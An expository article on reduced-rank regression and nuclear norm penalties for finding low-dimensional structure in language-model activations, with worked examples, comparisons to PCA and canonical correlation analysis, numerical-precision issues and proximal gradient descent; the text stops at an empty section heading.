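# Reduced-rank regression and nuclear norm penalties for finding low-dimensional structure in neural network activations

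## Regression on activations and what low rank means

Reduced-rank regression predicts many quantities at once from one set of inputs. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, gives each quantity separate weights, whereas reduced-rank regression predicts them all from the same few combinations of the inputs. A nuclear norm penalty also favours few combinations, but without fixing their number in advance. Both methods come from statistics and engineering, and are used in econometrics, chemistry and control. Researchers now also apply them to activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, where there are thousands of inputs but perhaps only a few combinations that matter.

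### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one list per token at every layer. Each of these lists is a vector called an activation.

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's embedding (its vector before any processing) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear projection and adds its result back through another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can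 have tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual coordinates of this vector have no special role, because the model would behave exactly the same if we rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices that connect to it. This is a reason to look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates, rather than individual coordinates. There is also some reason to expect few directions to be used at a time, since each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) works in a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

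### The model and three choices of Y

Stack the activations of n tokens as the rows of a matrix X, with p columns for the p activation dimensions. Put the q quantities to predict, the responses, in a second matrix Y with the same n rows. The model is

Y = XB + E

where B is the p by q coefficient matrix and E holds the errors. Column j of B contains the weights that predict response j. Subtracting the mean from every column of X and Y removes the need for an intercept.

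Labels are the most familiar choice of Y. A linear probe is a linear model trained on frozen activations to predict a label or quantity. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to collect activations with labels, fit a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) or a logistic regression, and use the prediction as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used one logistic probe per concept at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. Each probe computes σ(wᵀh + b), where w and b are the weights and offset for that concept, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and h is an activation averaged over token positions, so a row of X can represent more than one token.

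The weight vectors of 100 such probes, placed side by side, form a coefficient matrix B with 100 columns. According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), most studies train a probe per concept as though the concepts were independent, report the accuracy and discard the weights. That paper also trains its probes separately, but then recovers relations between concepts from the weights. A reduced-rank fit builds such relations into the estimation. Because Y must be numeric, the simplest version codes each label as 1 or 0 and uses squared error. *Asymptotic theory for maximum likelihood estimates in reduced-rank multivariate generalised linear models* (2017) traces extensions designed for categorical responses to work by Yee and Hastie in 2003.

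Y can also hold the activations of a later layer. Then q is often as large as p, and B describes how much of the later layer is linearly predictable from the earlier one. The 2024 paper *Talking Heads* gives a reason to try a low rank here. It found that in two language models, earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from those subspaces. One such subspace in GPT-2 had three dimensions.

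The last choice is a measurement from outside the model. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used language-model activations for the words people were hearing to predict recordings of their brain activity. In one of their datasets, nine participants with 1,330 electrodes in total listened to a 30-minute podcast. Each row of X contains the activations for one word, and each column of Y contains the recordings from one electrode at one time lag from the word's onset.

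A good fit shows that information about Y is linearly available in X, but not that the network uses it. A probe can score well by memorising which word is which, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing the direction and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, Wu and Pillow (2025) give the same warning to neuroscientists who use the method to relate two brain regions, because a third region that drives both could produce the same fit.

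### Singular values, rank and nuclear norm

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These stretch factors, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which pairs perpendicular input directions with perpendicular output directions and assigns a stretch factor to each pair.

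The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A matrix whose non-zero singular values are 3 and 1 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. The rank doesn't depend on how large these values are, so if the smaller one shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the rank is still 2, while the nuclear norm drops to 3.01.

A coefficient matrix for three activation dimensions and two responses might have rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (6, 8). Its columns, (3, 6, 6) and (4, 8, 8), are three and four times the vector (1, 2, 2). The singular values are 15 and 0, so the rank is 1 and the nuclear norm is 15. Both predictions depend on the activation only through its component along (1, 2, 2), and they differ only in the multiplier. Moving the activation any distance along (0, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2, 2), changes neither prediction.

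More generally, a B of rank r factors as UVᵀ, where U is p by r and V is q by r. The model first reduces the activation x to r numbers, Uᵀx, then predicts each response as its own weighted sum of them. Nothing else in x affects the predictions. The r-dimensional span of the columns of B is the input subspace, the set of activation directions that the fit uses. Wu and Pillow call the columns of U input axes, and the directions perpendicular to all of them private dimensions.

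Data can identify the input subspace but not the individual columns of U, because mixing those columns with any invertible r by r matrix and undoing the mixing in V leaves B unchanged. A claim that the third direction represents verb tense, for example, therefore depends on an extra convention for choosing and ordering the axes, while a claim about the subspace does not.

Low rank also suits a space without preferred coordinates. Rotating the activations rotates B but does not change its singular values. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Estimation of (near) low-rank matrices with noise and high-dimensional scaling*, describe a rank constraint as a form of sparsity that does not require choosing a basis first. A method that searched for a few important coordinates of the residual stream would give different answers after a rotation that leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

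### Why the largest variance is the wrong guide

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to find a few directions in activations, and it uses X alone. Suppose four tokens have the two-dimensional activations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their covariance matrix is XᵀX divided by 4, which has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The 5s are the variances of the two dimensions, and the 4s are their covariance, which is positive because the dimensions tend to rise and fall together. PCA finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches without rotating. It ranks them by their eigenvalues, which are the stretch factors and equal the variance along each direction. The first principal component lies along (1, 1) with variance 9, and the second lies along (1, −1) with variance 1. Keeping only the first therefore preserves 90% of the variance.

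Let the first response be the difference between the coordinates and the second be twice that difference. Then B has rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so its rank is 1. Both responses depend only on the direction that PCA discarded. A regression on the first principal component therefore predicts zero for every token, while a rank-1 regression on the original activations predicts both responses perfectly. Yuan, Ekici and colleagues (2007) showed in *Dimension reduction and coefficient estimation in multivariate linear regression* that, more generally, the principal components of the predictors need not contain a basis for the space in which the columns of B lie.

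Variance still matters, because a direction contributes its variance times the square of its singular value to the predictions, as Wu and Pillow explain. The B above has a singular value of about 3.16 on a direction of variance 1, so it contributes 10. Adding a component that reads (1, 1), a direction of variance 9, with a singular value of 1 and feeds a perpendicular combination of the responses would contribute 9. A regression limited to one direction would therefore still keep (1, −1), but only narrowly. Wu and Pillow also propose an index of how well the input subspace aligns with the high-variance directions, which runs from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible) and is 0 for the original rank-1 B.

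PCA and reduced-rank regression coincide when Y = X, meaning the task is to reconstruct the activations. With other responses, the two can differ greatly. In the podcast data, Paris and Finn found that reduced-rank regression needed an average of 20 directions to come within 1% of the best brain predictions, while PCA generally needed hundreds.

The covariance matrix also determines how much an error in B affects the predictions. In the example, an error of length one in the estimate of one column of B raises the mean squared error of the predictions by 9 if it lies along (1, 1), but by only 1 if it lies along (1, −1). The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, here 9, is the matrix's condition number. With a condition number of a million, an estimate could be badly wrong in a low-variance direction with little effect on the predictions. Prediction error, the squared distance between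 the fitted and true XB, can therefore be small while coefficient error, the squared distance between the fitted and true B, is large.

### An example at realistic size

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. If a researcher records its activations for 50,000 tokens and has 100 responses for each token, such as scores for 100 concepts, then n = 50,000, p = 4,096 and q = 100 in the notation above. If the true B has rank 5, the linear part of all 100 responses depends on the activations only through the same five directions.

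An unrestricted B has 4,096 × 100 = 409,600 free parameters. For a rank-5 B, the factor U has 20,480 entries and V has 500. We subtract 25 from the total because the five columns of U can be mixed without changing B if V is adjusted to match. That leaves 20,955 free parameters, about a twentieth as many. In general, a rank-r B has r(p + q − r) free parameters, which here is 5(4,096 + 100 − 5). The data contain 5 million response values, or about 12 per free parameter in the unrestricted fit and 239 in the rank-5 fit.

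This count only roughly measures how flexible the fit is. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2012) call it naive in *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression*, because the fit also uses the responses to select its five directions, which adds flexibility. PCA, by contrast, selects its directions without using Y.

Limiting the rank saves parameters only because the responses share directions in activation space. With one response, B is a single column with rank at most 1, so limiting the rank has no effect. Fitting 100 probes one at a time therefore means estimating all 409,600 numbers, regardless of what the concepts have in common.

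Exact rank 5 is an idealisation. A real B might have many non-zero singular values, most of them tiny. In *Optimal Selection of Reduced Rank Estimators of High-Dimensional Matrices*, Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010) consider a matrix of rank 100 with three large singular values and 97 close to zero. They argue that the useful quantity is the effective rank, which is the number of singular values of the signal XB that stand above the noise level.

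### From Anderson to the nuclear norm

Anderson (1951), in *Estimating Linear Restrictions on Regression Coefficients for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, assumed that the coefficient matrix has a given rank, derived maximum likelihood estimates of the linear restrictions this places on it, and gave a test of whether the rank equals a specified number. Izenman (1975), in *Reduced-rank regression for the multivariate linear model*, named the method, connected it to the problem of how many principal components to keep, and derived the large-sample distribution of the estimates.

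The use of the nuclear norm as a substitute for rank came from control engineering. Minimising the rank of a matrix under general linear constraints is very hard to do exactly, so Fazel, Hindi and Boyd (2001), in *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation*, proposed minimising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Among matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. The substitute already worked well in practice when Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2008), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, gave the first conditions under which it is guaranteed to find the matrix of lowest rank.

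Meanwhile, Yuan and colleagues had applied the penalty to the regression model Y = XB + E, calling it the Ky Fan norm. Least squares with a rank limit already had an exact solution, but they argued that choosing a whole number of directions is unstable, since a small change in the data can produce a very different estimate. Negahban and Wainwright then bounded the error of nuclear norm estimates from noisy data in settings where the matrix dimensions may exceed the sample size. According to Bunea and colleagues, all the theory up to 2010 for estimates with a fixed rank limit had assumed that the number of predictors stays fixed while the sample grows indefinitely. They dropped that assumption and also analyzed a penalty proportional to the rank.

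These theorems assume a true B of low or nearly low rank and independent errors with mean zero. Those that bound the coefficient error also require X to vary enough in every relevant direction. A researcher who reports that 100 concepts share five directions in a model's activations is making a claim about B and its input subspace, which accurate predictions alone cannot support. Do the theorems about recovering B hold when the rows of X are activations of a trained network?

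## Least squares with a limit on rank

Matrices of rank r are hard to search through because the average of two rank-1 matrices, for example, usually has rank 2. But with squared error, there is an exact formula for the best coefficient matrix of a given rank, and computing it takes only an ordinary regression followed by a principal component analysis. In *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression*, Greenberg and Avron (2025) credit Davies and Tso with a solution of this form, which projects the ordinary least-squares coefficients onto a smaller subspace.

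### The estimator in three steps

Wu and Pillow set out the calculation like this:

1. Fit ordinary least squares. This gives the coefficients B̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY and the fitted values Ŷ = XB̂.
2. Find the principal components of the fitted values, which are the eigenvectors of the q by q matrix ŶᵀŶ. Put the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues side by side as the columns of V.
3. Project the coefficients onto the span of those columns. The result is B̂VVᵀ.

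In the factored form B = UVᵀ, this means U = B̂V. If the responses are scores for 100 concepts and r is 5, each of the five columns of U is a weighted sum of the 100 weight vectors that separate least-squares probes would find. The reduced-rank fit therefore selects five directions within the span of those weight vectors.

The limit also confines the predictions to an r-dimensional subspace of the response space, which does not suit every Y. Greenberg and Avron point out that one-hot class labels do not lie in such a subspace if every class occurs in the data.

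The solutions for different ranks are nested. Going from rank 5 to rank 6 adds one column to V and leaves the other five unchanged, so a single decomposition gives the fit at every rank. *LRCC* (Fontanari, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compress language models. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with the low-rank matrix that best reproduces the layer's outputs, which is reduced-rank regression with Y = XW. The compressed model can then use more columns for some tokens and fewer for others.

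### Why the limit acts on the fitted values

For each response, ordinary least squares finds the combination of the columns of X that lies nearest to that column of Y. The residual Y − Ŷ is therefore perpendicular to every combination of the columns of X. Any other candidate B also makes predictions that are combinations of those columns, so the difference Ŷ − XB is perpendicular to the residual. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add:

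‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term on the right does not depend on B, so we only need to minimize the second. If B has rank at most r, so does XB, so XB cannot be closer to Ŷ than the best rank-r approximation is. Eckart and Young showed in 1936 that this approximation is ŶVVᵀ. Since ŶVVᵀ equals XB̂VVᵀ, the matrix from step 3 attains the minimum.

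The choice of coordinates for the activations therefore does not affect the predictions. Rescaling the columns of X, or mixing them with any invertible matrix, leaves Ŷ unchanged. The scale of the responses does affect the fit, because multiplying one column of Y by ten makes its squared errors count a hundred times as much. Responses without a common unit need rescaling first.

The fitted predictions are unique if the r-th and (r+1)-th singular values of Ŷ differ. For the coefficients to be unique as well, no activation dimension can be an exact linear combination of the others. If one is, many matrices of rank r make the same predictions on the data but use different input subspaces.

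### Keeping the direction that truncation discards

Truncating the singular value decomposition of the fitted B̂ to its r largest singular values gives the best rank-r approximation to B̂, but usually not the best predictions. Wu and Pillow illustrate the difference with two weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and two input coordinates with variances 1 and 9.

The four activations (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) have uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 9. Let the first response be twice the first coordinate and the second response equal the second coordinate. B then has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), with singular values 2 and 1. Truncation to rank 1 keeps the first coordinate because its weight is larger. But that coordinate contributes 2² × 1 = 4 to the variance of the predictions, while the second contributes 1² × 9 = 9. Rank-1 regression therefore keeps the second coordinate and has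 a mean squared error of 4 per token, compared with 9 for truncation. The two methods choose perpendicular input subspaces here, but they would agree if the variance of the second coordinate were below 4.

If we add errors of 3, −3, −3 and 3 to the first response on the four tokens, least squares still recovers B exactly, because these errors are uncorrelated with both coordinates. The errors raise the variance of the first response from 4 to 13, so a principal component analysis of the raw responses would now pick that response. Reduced-rank regression still picks the second, because step 2 uses only the fitted values. Its mean squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, where 9 is unavoidable and 4 is the error added by the rank limit. Truncation has a mean squared error of 9 + 9 = 18.

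Truncation and reduced-rank regression give the same answer when the inputs have equal variance in every direction, so that XᵀX is a multiple of the identity matrix. The variance of activations usually differs greatly between directions. A researcher who wants the shared directions of 100 trained least-squares probes therefore also needs the covariance of the activations, because the probe weights alone don't determine which directions matter for prediction.

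### Principal components regression and canonical correlation analysis

Principal components regression first finds the r directions of largest variance in X and then regresses Y on them. Its coefficient matrix also has rank at most r, so its error on the training data is never lower than that of reduced-rank regression. The two methods give the same fit when the leading r principal components of X span the input subspace that reduced-rank regression chooses. On new data, principal components regression can still have lower error, since it ignores the low-variance directions in which coefficients are hardest to estimate.

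Canonical correlation analysis looks for a combination of the inputs and a combination of the responses that have the highest possible correlation. The solution comes from the leading singular vectors of

(XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2)

The two outer factors remove all differences in variance in both the inputs and the responses. Wu and Pillow note that a pair of combinations can therefore be highly correlated yet explain very little of the variation in Y. In the example with errors, suppose we divide the second response by ten. Its predictable variance drops from 9 to 0.09, and rank-1 regression switches to the first response, where the predictable variance is 4. Canonical correlation analysis still selects the second response, because its correlation with the inputs is still 1, compared with about 0.55 for the first.

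| Method | What it optimises | When it matches reduced-rank regression |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated singular value decomposition of B̂ | Closeness to B̂ | Inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances |
| Principal components regression | Variance of X, then prediction of Y | Leading components of X span the fitted input subspace |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Correlation between combinations of X and Y | Responses are uncorrelated with equal variances |

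Minimizing squared error is reasonable for concept scores on a common scale. The choice between the two goals is less obvious for brain recordings, because an electrode with high variance may just be noisy.

### Adding a ridge penalty

With fewer tokens than activation dimensions, least squares can usually reproduce Y exactly, errors included. Then Ŷ = Y, and step 2 merely finds the principal components of the raw responses. The rank limit alone does not prevent this kind of overfitting. A common remedy is to add a ridge penalty and minimise

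‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

over matrices of rank at most r, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Greenberg and Avron give the exact solution, which they attribute to Mukherjee and Zhu. It adds p artificial rows to the data. In X these rows form √λ times the identity matrix, and in Y they are all zero. The squared error on the artificial rows is exactly λ‖B‖², so the three steps apply to the enlarged data without any change. Written out, the solution is B̂_λVVᵀ, where

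B̂_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

and V holds the leading r eigenvectors of YᵀXB̂_λ. The appendix of Wu and Pillow's tutorial derives this same matrix, which equals B̂_λᵀ(XᵀX + λI)B̂_λ. Their main text instead prints B̂_λᵀXᵀXB̂_λ, without the λ, and in general the eigenvectors of that matrix are different. Code for activations should use the appendix version.

Wu and Pillow tested the penalty on simulated data with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and a true B of rank 2. They drew the inputs and both factors of B from a standard normal distribution. The signal was weak, because the errors had a variance of 2,500 and the predictable part of each response had a variance of only about 100. They set λ to 100 by cross-validation, choosing the value that best predicted data left out of the fit, and ran 50 repetitions at each sample size. With few samples, the ridge version recovered the true B much more accurately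 than the unpenalized version. It also predicted better on recordings from visual cortex.

The simulated inputs had equal variance in every direction, which makes the test easy. Ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient along each principal component of X by d/(d + λ), where d is the component's eigenvalue of XᵀX. If λ is 1% of the largest eigenvalue, a component whose eigenvalue is a millionth of the largest keeps about 0.01% of its coefficient. Ridge therefore brings back some of the preference for high-variance directions that reduced-rank regression avoids, and it makes the fit depend on how the activation dimensions are scaled.

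Parkina and Rakhuba (2025), in *COALA*, use a related penalty to compress language models, but shrink the low-rank matrix towards the original weights instead of towards zero. They prove that the distance between the penalised and unpenalised solutions is at most proportional to the penalty. The constant in their bound is large when the r-th and (r+1)-th singular values of the layer's outputs are close. In that case, a small penalty could change which directions the fit keeps.

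### Allowing for correlated errors

Squared error treats all responses as equally noisy and their errors as unrelated. If the errors on one token have covariance matrix Σ, the maximum likelihood fit minimises

tr[(Y − XB)Σ⁻¹(Y − XB)ᵀ]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying Y by Σ^(−1/2) gives responses with uncorrelated errors of equal variance, so the method is to transform Y, apply the three steps, and transform back. The result is

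B̂ Σ^(−1/2) VVᵀ Σ^(1/2)

with V now holding the leading r eigenvectors of Σ^(−1/2)ŶᵀŶΣ^(−1/2). A noisy response gets less influence over the choice of directions.

In practice Σ is unknown. Wu and Pillow start with the identity matrix, fit B, estimate Σ from the residuals, and repeat until the estimates stop changing, which took between 1 and 10 rounds in their experiments. Their simulation again had 50 inputs, 50 outputs and rank 2, now with 1,000 samples. Every response had an error variance of 1 except the last, whose error variance they raised step by step. The advantage of the full-covariance version over the standard one grew as that error variance moved further from the others.

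The gain on their visual-cortex recordings was smaller than the gain from ridge, and they suggest that errors in the estimate of Σ may explain this. Σ quickly becomes harder to estimate as the number of responses grows. It has 5,050 distinct entries for 100 responses, but about 8.4 million for a map into a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Σ also describes only errors that different responses share on the same token, so it does not correct for errors that neighbouring tokens share.

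### Three formulas for the same fit

*On Reduced Rank Regression* (Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven, 2026) compares three ways to compute the estimator and proves that they all produce the same B. Two of the methods start from the second-moment matrices S = XᵀX/n and N = XᵀY/n. Below, [M]ᵣ is the best rank-r approximation to a matrix M.

- The Projected solution, due to Izenman, is S⁺NVVᵀ, where V holds the leading eigenvectors of NᵀS⁺N. S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S, which inverts S in the directions where X varies and is zero in the rest. This is the three-step procedure in another notation.
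- The Balanced solution is S^(−1/2)[S^(−1/2)N]ᵣ. It rescales the activations to equal variance in every direction, truncates there, and undoes the rescaling.
- The SXYZ solution, from a 2012 paper by Xiang and colleagues, avoids S and N. It takes the singular value decomposition X = PDQᵀ and returns QD⁻¹[PᵀY]ᵣ.

The formulas differ in cost. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven give these approximate operation counts for the case where p, q and r are similar:

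| Solution | n much larger than p | p much larger than n |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | np² | 20p³ |
| Balanced | np² | 20p³ |
| SXYZ | 10np² | np² |

They timed the three on synthetic data with up to a million samples and up to 1,000 inputs and outputs. SXYZ was fastest when n was smaller than p, and Projected was fastest otherwise. Balanced has the same computational complexity as Projected, but was much slower on a graphics processor because it needs a singular value decomposition, which is slower than the eigendecomposition Projected uses.

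Projected and Balanced can also handle data that do not fit in memory. S and N are averages over tokens, so a program can load one batch of activations, add its contribution to both matrices, and discard the batch. SXYZ, as they describe it, needs all of X in memory at once.

### Rounding errors with redundant activations

Formulas that agree in exact arithmetic can give different results on a computer. Single precision (float32) stores about seven significant digits and double precision (float64) about sixteen. Forming XᵀX squares the singular values of X, so if the largest is 10,000 times the smallest, XᵀX has a condition number of 100 million. In single precision, the smallest eigenvalues of XᵀX are lost to rounding error, even though the smallest singular values of X were still distinguishable.

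Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven tested this with inputs that had 1,000 dimensions but a rank of at most 500. With 10,000 samples and a fitted rank of 900, all three solutions had a mean squared error of 0.038 in double precision. In single precision on a GPU, the error was 0.042 for Projected, 5.6 for SXYZ and 32 for Balanced. In single precision on a CPU, all three stayed close to the double-precision result. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven recommend double precision whenever X may be ill-conditioned or rank-deficient, although it takes up to 2.5 times as long on a CPU and up to 14 times as long on a GPU.

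These errors are small relative to the variance of the simulated responses, which was roughly 500 million. Even an error of 32 is less than a ten-millionth of that. The experiment measured only the error of the predictions, not the error of B.

Rounding error did far more damage in *QuaSAR* (Lee, Chang and Yeh, 2026), which used activations from real image-recognition networks. The paper rounded each network's weights and activations to 4 bits to make the network smaller, then fitted linear regressions to predict and correct the resulting error in each layer. On one network, inverting XᵀX directly in single precision reduced accuracy to about 0.1% in three of five runs. Some layers had a negative R² (the share of variance explained), as low as −68.6, on the data used to fit the regressions. A correctly solved least-squares problem with an intercept cannot have a negative R² on that data.

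Omitting the correction for the layer with an R² of −68.6 lowered accuracy by 1.05 percentage points, more than omitting any other layer's correction did. Existing methods would have skipped this layer, because they treat a negative R² as evidence that a layer's error is not linearly predictable. With probes, a failed calculation could similarly be mistaken for evidence that a concept is not linearly present. Every layer that failed had at least one eigenvalue indistinguishable from zero. A large condition number did not predict failure, since the layer with the largest one did not fail.

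Lee and colleagues repaired the fits by dropping every direction whose eigenvalue was below a thousandth of the largest, which gave 81.42% accuracy, compared with 81.64% for ridge. Rounding to 4 bits makes activations more redundant, so fits to full-precision activations should fail less often, although Lee and colleagues argue that some layers are nearly rank-deficient even at full precision. Their cutoff would be risky in a search for concepts because, like principal components regression, it drops low-variance directions regardless of how well they predict Y.

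Parkina and Rakhuba avoid forming XᵀX by factoring X as QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length one and R is a p by p triangular matrix. They then work with R, which has the same singular values as X. On activations from a small Llama 3 model, methods based on XᵀX produced low-rank weights with large errors at every rank, compared with a double-precision reference. R can also be computed in batches, by stacking each new batch under the R from the previous ones and factoring again. Appending the columns of Y to X before factoring extends this to any responses, so batching does not require second-moment matrices.

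The choice of solver may still have little effect on predictions. When Fontanari and colleagues compressed Llama-2-7B to 90% of its parameters, the QR method and a method based on XᵀX both gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 7.27. Their average accuracies on seven reasoning tests were 54.2% and 54.5%. This is probably because the errors fall mostly in low-variance directions, but they could undermine a claim about which directions a fit uses.

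### Fitting 50,000 or a million tokens

For Llama-3.1-8B, with p = 4,096 and 100 responses, Projected needs fewer operations than SXYZ when the sample size is well above p. By Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven's counts, SXYZ would need about five times as many operations as Projected for 50,000 tokens and nine times as many for a million. With 1,000 tokens, Projected would need about 17 times as many as SXYZ.

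In single precision, the activations take up 0.8 gigabytes for 50,000 tokens and 16 gigabytes for a million. In double precision, S takes 134 megabytes and N about 3, regardless of the number of tokens. It is therefore sensible to convert each batch to double precision, add its contribution to S and N, and add a ridge penalty before inverting. Centring also needs care, because Wu and Pillow point out that an uncentred fit can use one of its r directions for the mean.

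Storing S, N and YᵀY separately for several subsets of the data lets you compute the held-out error for any rank and any λ without reloading the activations. By the same count, the million-token fit needs only about 18 trillion operations, while running the model on those tokens to collect the activations takes hundreds of times more. Fitting in single precision would therefore save so little time that it is rarely worthwhile.

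## The nuclear norm penalty and how it shrinks a fit

A rank limit keeps each direction at full strength or drops it. The nuclear norm penalty weakens all the directions together, and the weakest reach zero first. The penalised fit minimises

½‖Y − XB‖² + τ‖B‖∗

where ‖B‖∗ is the nuclear norm of B and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher chooses τ instead of a rank, and the rank follows from the fit.

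### Why the sum of singular values can replace the rank

If a matrix has a single entry b, its rank is 0 when b = 0 and 1 otherwise, and its nuclear norm is |b|. For b between −1 and 1, a convex function that never exceeds the rank is at most 0 at b = 0 and at most 1 at b = ±1, so it cannot rise above the straight lines joining those points, which form the graph of |b|. The nuclear norm is therefore the largest such function. The same holds for larger matrices if no singular value exceeds 1. If the bound is M instead of 1, Recht and colleagues show that the largest such function is ‖B‖∗/M.

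The rank of a matrix is at least its nuclear norm divided by its largest singular value. For singular values of 10, 6, 2.5 and 1, this lower bound is 19.5/10 = 1.95, while the rank is 4. The nuclear norm is therefore a loose substitute for rank when the singular values are very unequal.

The penalty also produces low rank for a geometric reason. As Cai, Candès and Shen (2008) point out in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, the matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 are exactly the weighted averages of rank-1 matrices whose singular value is at most 1. This set has sharp corners and edges at low-rank matrices, and the minimum of a smooth function over such a set often lies on one of them. The corresponding set for a ridge penalty is a round ball with no corners.

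### Soft thresholding

With orthonormal predictors, meaning that the columns of X are perpendicular and have length one, the penalised fit has an exact formula. By the Pythagoras argument for reduced-rank regression, the squared error is a constant plus ‖XB̂ − XB‖², where B̂ is the least-squares fit. Multiplying by an orthonormal X does not change lengths, so the problem becomes minimising

½‖B̂ − B‖² + τ‖B‖∗

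Let dᵢ be the singular values of B̂ and bᵢ those of B, both in decreasing order. For given bᵢ, von Neumann's trace inequality implies that B is closest to B̂ when the two matrices have the same singular vectors. We can then minimise ½(dᵢ − bᵢ)² + τbᵢ separately for each singular value, with bᵢ ≥ 0. The slope in bᵢ is bᵢ − dᵢ + τ, so the minimum is at dᵢ − τ if that is positive and at zero otherwise. Lowering each singular value by τ, but not below zero, is called soft thresholding.

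Suppose that B̂ has singular values 10, 6, 2.5 and 1, and that only the first two reflect real structure. The nuclear norm penalty removes the third only if τ is at least 2.5, and τ = 2.5 cuts the first two to 7.5 and 3.5. A rank limit of 2 leaves them at 10 and 6. The rank limit adds 2.5² + 1² = 7.25 to the squared error on the training data, while the nuclear norm penalty adds 19.75. The penalty also raises the ratio of the first singular value to the second from 1.7 to 2.1. A ridge penalty would divide all four values by the same number and remove none.

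Some shrinkage is desirable, because errors in Y tend to inflate the singular values of the fit. But the errors usually inflate large values less than small ones, so a τ large enough to remove noise tends to shrink the strong directions too much. The τ that predicts best is often a compromise that keeps too many directions, as Bunea and colleagues found in simulations.

An advantage of soft thresholding is that the fit changes gradually as the data change. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and new data move the third singular value from 2.4 to 2.6. Soft thresholding raises the fitted value from 0 to 0.1, while a rule that leaves every singular value above 2.5 unchanged and sets the rest to 0 raises it from 0 to 2.6.

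### Proximal gradient descent for general predictors

Activations are far from orthonormal, and for general predictors the penalised fit has no formula. The usual method is proximal gradient descent, which alternates between improving the fit and soft thresholding:

1. Start with B = 0 and a step size s of at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX.
2. Move B in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. This gives Z = B + sXᵀ(Y − XB).
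3. Compute the singular value decomposition of Z, subtract sτ from each singular value, and replace any negative result with zero. The resulting matrix is the new B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.

This works because we can replace the squared error with a simpler function that equals it at the current B, is never below it elsewhere, and curves equally in every direction. Minimising this function plus the penalty is the orthonormal problem with Z in place of B̂ and sτ in place of τ. Each pass minimises this sum, so it can't raise the original objective.

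Take again the activations (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), whose coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 9. Let the first response be four times the first coordinate and the second response equal the second coordinate, so that B̂ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 36, so s can be 1/36. With τ = 8, the exact solution has diagonal entries 2 and about 0.78, and the first pass gives about 0.22 and 0.78. The second coefficient is therefore correct after one pass. Each pass closes only a ninth of the first coefficient's remaining gap, so that coefficient needs 40 passes to come within 1% of its exact value.

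The ninth comes from the condition number of 9. With a condition number of a million, the same calculation gives about 4.6 million passes for the slowest direction. The objective can converge much sooner. *Convex Latent Effect Logit Model via Sparse and Low-rank Decomposition* (2021) gives a general bound, proportional to 1/ε, on the number of passes needed to bring the objective within ε of its minimum. Accelerated versions of the algorithm also exist. But stopping early leaves the coefficients of low-variance directions too close to zero, so a researcher could mistake an unfinished calculation for evidence that those directions don't matter.

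The largest useful τ is the largest singular value of XᵀY (36 in the example), because the solution is B = 0 for any τ at or above it. A search can start there and decrease τ, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation for large matrices. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) applies the penalty to a language model's weights during training and avoids the decomposition by approximating the subtraction using only matrix multiplications. However, a singular value smaller than the amount subtracted crosses zero instead of stopping there, so the result may not have exact zeros. A probe fitted this way would need a separate cutoff to determine its rank.

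### Penalising B or the fitted values

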